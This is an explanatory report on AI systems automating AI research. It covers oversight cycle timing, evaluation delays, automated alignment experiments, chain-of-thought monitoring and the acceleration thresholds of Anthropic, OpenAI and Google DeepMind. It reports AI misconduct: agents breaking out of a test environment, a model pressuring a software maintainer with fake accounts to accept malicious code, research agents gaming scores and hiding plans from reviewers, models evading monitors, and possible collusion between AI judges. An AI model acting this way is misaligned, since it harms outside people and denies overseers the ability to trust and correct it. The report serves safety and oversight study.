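Both arguments are more convincing about AI in the wider world than about AI research. A frontier developer already has plenty of research problems, computers that can return many of the answers within hours, and staff who are eager to use the results. It doesn't have to wait for other institutions, such as hospitals, to change. Slow adoption could limit the revenue that pays for chips, but it wouldn't stop a company from using its own models to build the next ones, and its safety plan has to work when it does.

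### Weak and strong recursion

Some of the disagreement is about what people fear. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes about this in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps make better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more and better iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as he knows has never happened.

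Ball sees METR's findings at Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR found faster improvement on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them. He also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that companies have hugely expanded the computing power they use to run models, including for research. He thinks the loop of AI improving AI still depends on how much capital its owners can raise. He thinks handing control of AI development to AI would be a bad idea, but he doesn't want governments to ban the use of AI in AI research.

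The distinction is more useful for deciding who is in control than for predicting the pace. Low returns on improvement, rather than human involvement, kept progress in iron and railways from running away. According to Cunningham and colleagues, in industries from farming to semiconductors, a 1% improvement in technology makes the next improvements come less than 1% faster. If the returns in AI are higher, weak recursion could accelerate too. In Tadepalli's model, the loop can run away even though the share of research that AI can do never quite reaches 100%, because the outcome depends on how fast the human share shrinks.

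Ball thinks even weak recursion could make frontier AI improve faster than ever over the next year or so, and that this could significantly increase the risks from the most capable systems.

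## Can progress be smooth on a chart and still too fast to oversee?

Bottlenecks may prevent runaway acceleration in automated research, but safety work could fall behind even at a much slower pace of progress. Google DeepMind assumes that capability grows approximately continuously with inputs, but people, laws and many safety tests operate on calendar time. If a company makes rapid progress, its AI gains more new abilities between checks, even if none appears suddenly.

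OpenAI warned of this danger as early as 2023. In its Preparedness Framework, which set out its rules for assessing new models, it wrote that self-improving AI could produce a burst of gains that would "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react" (quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*). In its primer of 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safeguards. Those are the main parts of an oversight cycle. Sarma and colleagues at RAND have a similar worry about governments. They think capability gains could arrive faster than institutions can absorb them.

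Both organisations describe what could happen. AISI also says progress could slow down, and RAND found it unclear how much AI is speeding up research.

### What passes in one cycle

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. As a rough illustration, if an oversight cycle takes three months, it rises by about 3.75 points during each cycle at that pace.

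| Pace (illustration) | Points a year | Points per three-month cycle | Cycle needed to keep the gain at 3.75 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 15 | 3.75 | 13 weeks |
| 1.4 times | 21 | 5.25 | 9 weeks |
| 2 times | 30 | 7.5 | 6.5 weeks |
| 5 times | 75 | 18.75 | 18 days |
| 20 times | 300 | 75 | 4 to 5 days |

Some of these paces come from real estimates, though not of the whole frontier. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about twice the company's earlier pace. 80,000 Hours reports that the philosopher Toby Ord prefers 1.4 times, because Mythos came from a much larger training run and may have produced a one-off gain. Transformer cites research based on interviews with AI researchers that puts the possible increase at 2 to 20 times.

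GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra were about 13 months apart. At five times today's pace, AI would advance by slightly more than the difference between them in one cycle, so a developer that began testing a model like GPT-5 would have something stronger than Astra by the time it trusted its safeguards. Astra was the first model for which OpenAI couldn't rule out the most serious level of cyber capability in its rules, so safeguards designed for GPT-5 would not have been enough for it.

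A smooth curve still gives warning. A developer that trusts the curve can estimate when a score will rise by 19 points and start preparing now, which is an advantage over sudden jumps. But the curve predicts a general score much better than it predicts how a model will misbehave. Someone who had foreseen Astra's score in August 2025 would still not have known that a swarm of OpenAI's agents would break out of a test environment the following July.

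### Testing by compute and testing by the calendar

Early safety frameworks scheduled tests by both effective compute and time. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute (which counts better methods as extra chips) had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval to six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

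A compute rule fits the assumption of continuity well because it spaces tests by inputs. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index. If other growth in effective compute adds as many points per doubling, a fourfold rise adds 9 points. A gain of that size takes about seven months at 15 points a year, three and a half months at twice that rate, and six weeks at five times that rate.

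The gain between tests therefore stays at 9 points, but the testers have less time. If a round takes three months, then at five times today's pace the next round is due when the testers are only halfway through. Unfinished rounds then pile up unless the developer has to finish each one before training further, in which case it would slow to the pace of its testers.

Under a calendar rule, staff always have the same time to finish testing, but the models change more between tests when progress speeds up. If progress becomes five times as fast, the gain between tests rises from 3.75 points to 18.75 with tests every three months, and from 7.5 to 37.5 with tests every six months.

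The phrase "three months of fine-tuning progress" could refer to an amount of progress or a length of time. If it means the amount of progress that used to take three months, then at five times the earlier pace the next test is due after 18 days. If it means three calendar months, five times as much progress can happen before the next test is due.

Testing at whichever point came first would protect better than either rule alone, provided the company could measure effective compute. Automated research makes this measurement more difficult because much of its contribution comes from better methods and tools, which are harder to count than chips.

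The newer rules rely more on judgement. Anthropic's current policy calls for both Risk Reports every three to six months and extra analyses of significantly more capable models. Google DeepMind's 2025 revisions replaced the fixed multiple with regular tests, using a warning score low enough to flag a dangerous capability before the next round of tests.

That warning score would have to be lower if progress were faster. If tests are three months apart, it must be at least 3.75 points below the danger level at today's pace, and at least 18.75 points below it at five times that pace. A warning score set that low will often trigger for models that are far from dangerous, and staff may stop taking the warnings seriously.

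### How long the checks take

Finding a weakness can be quick. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the red team at AISI, which has about 100 employees, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the model was announced in April 2026. But the developer then still has to fix the weakness, and the red team has to check the fix.

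AISI has also had to investigate its own failure. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, models it was testing for cyber capabilities tried to hack real people and organisations. Claude Mythos, for example, used several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* credits AISI with publishing a 35-page technical report within a week of discovering the problem.

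AISI could describe the incident within days, but fixing the cause and understanding it took longer. When AISI published an update on the security of its evaluations on 1 October, some of the work was still unfinished. Its analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, apparently the same episode, took about twelve weeks to appear and was published on 23 October.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much can change during an outside review. It took eleven weeks, and ETV Bharat quoted McCandlish as saying that the two organisations had begun the process "earlier in the year". According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October. So Anthropic finished training at least one new model, and probably two, while METR was still working.

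Simply shortening such a review to save time would be risky. Infobae reports that METR's understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and that METR still wasn't confident in it at the end. If METR had stopped after five weeks, it might have reached a different conclusion.

Reviews of written risk reports take about as long. On 5 November, METR gave its verdict on models that Anthropic had on 15 July, sixteen weeks earlier. If METR had found the risk to be high, staff could already have been using those models for months. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February report on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, a stronger model than any the report covered.

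Laws take even longer. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which covers large AI developers, in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control* notes that the EU's act requires risk assessments and adversarial tests, and that New York's act and a similar Californian law require safety frameworks and incident reports. None of these three laws limits how quickly models can improve.

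The next table applies the illustration to some of these durations.

| Check | Time it took | Points at today's pace | At 2 times | At 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's findings on Mythos, after the announcement | 6 days | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, from attack to report | About 6 weeks | 1.7 | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| METR's assessment inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 3.2 | 6.3 | 15.9 |
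| AISI's July incident, to the published analysis of its cause | About 12 weeks | 3.5 | 6.9 | 17.3 |
| METR's verdict on Anthropic's models of 15 July | 16 weeks | 4.6 | 9.2 | 23.1 |
| RAISE Act, from signature to effect | About a year | 15 | 30 | 75 |

Most of these checks cover only part of an oversight cycle, because they end with a finding and someone else then has to put the safeguard in place. So three months is not an especially pessimistic assumption for the whole cycle. But some of the work can overlap. A developer can start to fix a fault before outsiders publish their report, and METR's findings would have reached Anthropic's staff before the public.

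Even advice to governments can go out of date when AI advances quickly. The first International AI Safety Report, an expert review for policymakers, came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to publish an update before the next edition because an annual report could no longer keep up.

### Models at work before outsiders test them

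These delays would matter less if a model could not be used until the checks were complete. But CSET, the Georgetown centre that held the July 2025 workshop, found that internal deployment is common. Models deployed this way work on research before their release.

Anthropic's staff were already using a preview version of Mythos in March 2026, when the company asked them how much it helped. Anthropic announced the model in April, and AISI's findings appeared after that. By then, Mythos could already have contributed to its successors.

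According to Inc. Russia, AISI raised the problem again in its 30 November letter to the British prime minister, warning that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers may therefore learn very late what AI can do. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but Lorica notes that even METR could not use the company's unreleased models without restriction.

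An internal research model can also do damage that a faulty chatbot usually can't, because its work goes into the next model. Sarma and colleagues point out that such systems have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and warn that someone who compromised one could subtly influence the development of future AI. AISI's primer adds that each generation shapes the next more as AI does more of the work. Outsiders who test the next model might see the result of such a fault without being able to trace its source.

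Waiting longer before public release doesn't solve this. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* points out that companies which hold back finished models can still develop new ones as fast as before. The gap between the public's models and the company's own can then grow. If a company's models improved by 30 points a year and it held each one back for six months, its best internal model would be 15 points ahead of anything the public could use.

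A wait protects the oversight cycle only if it applies to internal research. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a short wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes speed limits on self-improvement among five principles for a future law.

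Fourteen days would be long enough for a first look like AISI's at Mythos. An eleven-week assessment like METR's would fit into 90 days but not 60. The rule also allows the model to work on safety and security straight away. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself where safety work ends and capability work begins, and that outsiders can't currently see whether it keeps to the rule. The first objection is hard to answer completely, because a better way to find a model's mistakes can also help make the next model more capable.

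### Tests that run out

Testing more often doesn't help if the tests are too easy for the models. METR can't reliably measure task lengths beyond about 16 hours, so its tests may not distinguish a model that can manage 20-hour tasks from one that can manage 100-hour ones.

Longer tests are slow to make, because testers have to design tasks that take skilled people days or weeks and find out how long those people need. Suppose a team makes its longest tasks four times as long every six months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months and the team stays ahead. If the doubling time falls to two months, it grows eightfold in six months and the team falls behind.

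Testers also have to guess how much room for improvement to leave in a test. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* notes that the February estimate predates Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If AISI had designed a test in November to last a year, it would have left less than half the room needed at the newer rate.

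Once models score near the top of a test, a developer can no longer use it to argue that a model is too weak to cause harm. The developer has to show instead that its safeguards work, which usually takes longer. The test also stops measuring how fast models are improving, which makes the assumption of smooth progress hardest to check when the developer most needs to rely on it. If every new model scores 98%, nobody can tell from that test whether the last three months brought 4 points of underlying progress or 19.

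New evidence may not settle the matter quickly either. CSET warns that people who disagree about automated research also make different assumptions about how the research works, so they may read the same data differently. It may therefore be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out. The Institute for Security and Technology, which has started a project on the subject, says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

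### Which checks can go faster?

The best counterargument is that oversight can speed up too. Computers can run thousands of tests at once, and AI can search the results for signs of trouble. AISI's red team already uses an algorithm that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts. AISI has also introduced Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely. Anthropic's automated attacks on its own biological weapons filters show how much time automation can save.

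Developers and governments can also do much of the slow work in advance. They can write tests far too hard for today's models and agree on outside evaluators' access before a new model exists. Having evaluators already working inside a company would save the months of preparation that came before METR's review. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring, the transparency of automated research and managing its risks. A law could give a regulator powers that take effect when a model reaches a certain capability, so that legislators wouldn't have to pass a new law each time.

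In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop a way to pace automated research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, assessed the argument that governments should develop it before they need it. RAND's Rachel Steratore told Marketplace that now is the time to prepare.

But some checks depend on events that AI can't speed up. Anthropic's safety case for Opus 4.6, for example, relied partly on months of experience with its predecessor. A million simulated conversations in a day may reveal more faults than an ordinary test, but they can't show what real users will do with a model, or what it will do in a situation that nobody thought to simulate. Laboratory trials with human participants also take time, as does fixing problems in the outside world, such as the software flaws that Mythos found.

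It is also hard to prepare a specific fix for a failure nobody has foreseen. OpenAI's staff had to use its long-running model before they knew which new tests it needed. General precautions, such as limiting what a model can access, help with unforeseen failures, but someone still has to investigate each one.

People have to decide which risks to accept. AI can prepare the evidence, but legislators need time to debate it, and company leaders need time to understand what they are approving. According to Inc. Russia, AISI warns in its letter that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to rely on other AI systems to check them. Mistakes that those systems miss could affect the next generation of AI, so people would also need time to find out whether the checkers are reliable.

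The slow parts limit how much automation can help, just as they do in research. Suppose that in a 13-week cycle, running tests and building safeguards take nine weeks, and human review and decisions take four. If AI makes the nine-week part ten times faster, the cycle falls to just under five weeks. At five times today's pace of progress, each cycle would then see about 7 points of progress instead of nearly 19, which is still almost twice as much as today. Above 3.25 times today's pace, the four weeks of human work alone would see more than the 3.75 points that today's full cycle does, even if AI did everything else instantly.

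## Can AI-assisted safety research keep pace?

Unless people can review AI systems faster than they do now, AI will have to do most of the remaining safety work for oversight to keep up with automated research. All three developers are counting on this. OpenAI considers automated alignment research so urgent that, according to Pachocki, it has chosen not to focus on making its models better at mathematics, though it believes it could. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that as AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research becomes increasingly important for safety research to "keep pace". Google DeepMind has made the most explicit argument for this approach.

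### Progress per hour of safety work

Shah and colleagues expect AI to assist safety researchers at first, then take on increasingly complex tasks, and eventually do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor". They see automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as the main aim of that research, but they think safety work will fall behind without automation.

Shah and colleagues use the same argument to answer the worry about sudden progress. Under approximate continuity, capability can still jump from one month to the next if research effort surges. They argue that such a jump would look "more on trend" if we plotted it against the amount of thinking, by people and AI, that went into preparing for it.

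Suppose AI gains 15 points a year on some index of capability while a company's safety staff do 150 researcher-years of work. That is 10 researcher-years of safety work for each point. If progress becomes five times as fast, AI gains 75 points a year, and the same staff can do only two researcher-years of work for each point. But if AI adds as much safety work as 600 more people would, the figure returns to 10. Capability would still rise five times as fast per year, but no faster than before relative to safety work.

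Safety research can keep pace only if the company gives it enough computing power and AI speeds it up about as much as it speeds up capability work. People also need to be able to check the results and trust the AI that produces them. Even then, some checks take months, however many researchers a company has. Shah and colleagues expect the handover to AI to be a time of elevated risk, because people will have to make decisions quickly.

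Anthropic has run two experiments that show how much of this work AI can already do.

### Supervising a stronger model

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studies a small version of this problem, in which a weak model stands in for the people and a stronger one for the AI. The weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. This is the April 2026 experiment in which Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap and two human researchers closed 23%.

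The two people tuned four existing methods, while nine agents, costing about $22 an hour each, worked in parallel for five days. The agents did much better when each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas. They did worse when given a fixed workflow.

The 97% and 23% figures are for one task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also gives results for the two best methods on new tasks. One recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, still twice the human result. The other recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

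The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which could easily have been noise. Wen and colleagues tested only this one method and suspect that they adapted it too crudely. But the agents had developed their methods on models far smaller than Claude and tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

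### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The other experiment was closer to a safety team's everyday work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

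For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants), with the other failures in between. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

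For comparison, 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and reported the best. If random error in the scores had a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about eight points too high. The agents' lead also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human idea. But when Anthropic compared the best method with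 the best human idea, the agents were ahead by only about 20%.

More surprisingly, human guidance didn't help. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. On tasks like these, experienced researchers may have little to add once the work has begun. But people had still chosen which failures to study and how to measure them.

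### Why a score makes automation easier

In both experiments, an agent could try something, get a score, and try again hundreds of times without asking anyone for guidance. Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem partly because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", and warned that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat. For instance, researchers have no answer key for whether a model would seize power the first time it had the chance.

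Capability research has more tasks with clear scores than alignment research does, such as making code run faster or getting more mathematics problems right. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. If so, automated researchers will probably become good at much of capability research before they master the vaguer parts of alignment.

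Safety research could fall behind if AI can do even a modestly smaller share of it than of capability research. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of capability research and 60% of safety research tenfold, while the rest stays at human speed. Capability research would then be about 3.6 times as fast overall, and safety research about 2.2 times as fast.

Chen and colleagues expect a gap of this kind. Some failures are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a benchmark for them, so an agent has no score to improve. Others may appear only after a model has been working for days. An agent can try hundreds of ideas if each takes half an hour to test, but very few if each takes a week. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will continue to improve, but more slowly than capability.

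Anthropic has two reasons for more optimism. First, very large numbers of cheap experiments may partly make up for the agents' lack of research taste. Second, if agents found a way for weak models to supervise strong ones in any field, Anthropic could use it to train agents to judge work that has no clear score. That would remove much of the problem, but there is no sign yet in the production test on Claude Sonnet 4 that the agents have found such a method.

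### Enough computing power

The experiments so far have been cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of Claude and $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those prices, a developer could afford thousands of automated safety researchers.

Safety research will need more computing power if it moves to failures that appear only in large models or over long tasks, because studying them takes many long runs on the same chips that capability researchers want. If AI is equally useful to both groups, a company can keep them in balance by giving safety a constant share of its computing power. But if it cuts that share from 10% to 5% to catch a competitor, safety researchers can do only about half as much to prepare for each gain in capability.

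Outsiders would have trouble noticing such a cut, given how little RAND's researchers found developers to report about their use of computing power.

### Checking the work

The agents in both experiments cheated. In the weak-to-strong study, one agent found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. On coding tasks, the model had to judge whether a program was correct, but agents ran the program to find out. Others worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found more. Anthropic disqualified the results where it caught cheating.

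Chen and colleagues took more precautions. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. A separate copy of Claude compared the paper with the code. Another examined the agents' work afterwards and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it had copied a benchmark's format into its training data or hidden a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt.

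That is a low rate, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. A hidden benchmark can also expose a trick that a reviewer has missed, but problems without a score don't have that protection. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and co-workers, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because people's flawed judgement lets errors through.

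People can check AI agents' research without redoing it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than it would have taken to invent them. They expect this time saving to shrink if developers reward agents only for results, since nothing would then push the agents towards ideas that people can follow.

Google DeepMind's main proposal for harder cases is debate, in which two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's answers and a person judges between them. Shah and colleagues give the example of a contract several thousand pages long. A lawyer would need a very long time to check all of it, but could quickly judge a few lines that one of the systems had flagged as a mistake.

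Debate works only if lies are easier to expose than to defend. A dishonest debater might break a false claim into many smaller ones, so that neither system can find the false step. The experiments that Shah and colleagues review gave mixed results. In one, when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was not significantly better than asking the weaker judge directly. The method might still work with better training, but a company that had to rely on it soon would be taking a considerable risk.

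### Each model helps to align the next

In bootstrapping, a developer uses a model it has already aligned to help align the next one, which can then help with the one after that. Each model would oversee one only slightly more capable than itself, so people would not have to supervise a vastly more capable system directly.

Chen and colleagues tried one such step. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the safety of an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had received only a little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect score. Anthropic's full alignment training, which the released version of Opus 4.8 received, closed 72%.

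This is an encouraging result for a procedure that used only about 2,400 training examples. But the 65% comes from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, and it covers only ten failures. The researchers also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The two models were also close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a difference of about seven weeks at the recent pace of progress.

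Shah and colleagues discuss bootstrapping for AI judges, in which an earlier model grades a new model's behaviour. They say it works well to the extent that the earlier model really is aligned, because only then can the developer expect it to do its best. A judge that merely appeared aligned might collude by deliberately not reporting the new model's misbehaviour. The developer would then train the new model on false grades and might use it as the next judge.

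Google DeepMind's other line of defence, which limits the damage a misaligned model can do, does not automatically solve this problem, because the right limits depend on the model's job. Isolation can stop a coding agent from reaching other systems, but it can't make a model acting as a judge report what it has seen.

Shah and colleagues suggest planting known failures among the examples a judge has to grade. To protect a misbehaving model, the judge would have to overlook the model's failures reliably, because the developer could probably correct or catch the model if even half of them were reported. If the judge couldn't tell planted failures from real ones and overlooked one in ten at random, it would have less than a 0.003% chance of reporting all of 100 planted failures.

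The test fails if the judge can recognise the planted examples, or if the two models share a signal that none of those examples contains. Developers can make signalling harder by rewording the new model's outputs and removing irrelevant details before the judge sees them.

This test is harder to apply to an automated researcher, which has many more ways to do harm than a judge that only gives grades. The researcher may choose the experiments and write the training data for its successor. Using many agents may add to the problem. According to a study summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents produce solutions that are more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents.

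### Reading a model's reasoning

Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating in the August experiment, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tended to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. The company warned that future models might not do so.

Monitoring that reasoning, or chain of thought, has been one of the developers' best ways to find out what a model is trying to do. OpenAI said in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that this can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. Researchers from all three developers, including Pachocki and Rohin Shah, had already recommended more work on the method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They also called it "fragile" and warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

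For a while, the evidence was reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' poor control as good news for safety, since a model that can't control what it writes in its chain of thought will find it hard to hide anything.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding of "a substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models. In tests, models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitors. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the models to evade monitoring. It had seen no evidence of models hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, and overall Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

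So Astra seems to behave better than its predecessor but to be harder to check. A developer can accept that in a single model if its other test results are good. Being hard to check is a bigger problem for bootstrapping, where the developer has to know that a model is aligned before letting it work on the next one.

The trend may also spread beyond OpenAI. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its thinking without writing it down. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

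Pachocki, who expects weak monitoring to hold back AI progress, concedes that alignment may not outpace general intelligence by enough. If developers continue without reliable monitoring, they could still report enormous amounts of automated safety research for each gain in capability, but they shouldn't count research that nobody can trust as preparation.

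## What do the developers' rules require if AI research accelerates?

If a developer can't fully trust its automated safety research, it needs to know when capability research has become too fast for people to oversee. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published voluntary rules with such a warning point, or acceleration threshold. This is a level of AI-driven speed-up, or of AI research ability, at which the rules call for stronger safeguards or a halt.

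### Anthropic's line: two years of progress in one

Anthropic sets its threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers got twice as much done. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities.

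This makes the threshold harder to reach because some progress comes from computing power, so doubling researchers' output doesn't double the overall pace.

The speed-up also has to come from AI, since Anthropic's wording is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". METR attributes about 80% of the extra progress at Anthropic to AI. If that share stayed the same and Anthropic counted only AI's part, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times its baseline to cross the company's threshold.

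In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that by then Anthropic plans to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development. Anthropic also has to justify the remaining risk in its regular Risk Reports. The policy doesn't require a halt, though in version 3.1 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

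Anthropic decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold. Since version 3.2 of its rules, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the directors, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and has to approve the reviewer. But according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical.

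OpenAI rates a model High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI sees this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. By then, it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that it will need at the next level.

OpenAI's specific guidelines for a model that is High in self-improvement mention only security controls. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. It is odd that the self-improvement guidelines don't include these safeguards, because a model that speeds up research is used mostly inside the company. A more general rule requires effective safeguards before OpenAI deploys any High model, but doesn't specify them for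 self-improvement.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The lagging indicator is a new generation of model, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. That pace, for example four weeks per generation, has to continue "sustainably for several months".

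OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard and judges whether it has met it, so it decides when the halt ends. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 analysis, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out the standard. The same halt applies to Critical cybersecurity capabilities, and by November 2026 OpenAI was releasing models with that rating. So a Critical rating for self-improvement would probably interrupt development while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but it wouldn't necessarily end the automation of research.

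OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

These rules date from April 2025. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with new laws, it still called them the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it said it was rewriting them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it was still using the High and Critical levels in November.

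### Google DeepMind and the choice of yardstick

One threshold in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the February 2025 version gave twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 as an example. Another is for AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. In September 2025, the company revised the framework to extend its safety reviews for models at these levels to large-scale internal use as well as public release.

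| Developer and level | Threshold | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress in overall capabilities | Much stronger security, monitoring of internal AI development, and a Risk Report; no required halt |
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to a mid-career research engineer for every researcher | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
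| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Substantially faster AI progress, or AI that can replace any team working on AI | A safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

All three developers define at least one threshold in terms of calendar time. These thresholds are useful because Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity does not rule out rapid progress in calendar time.

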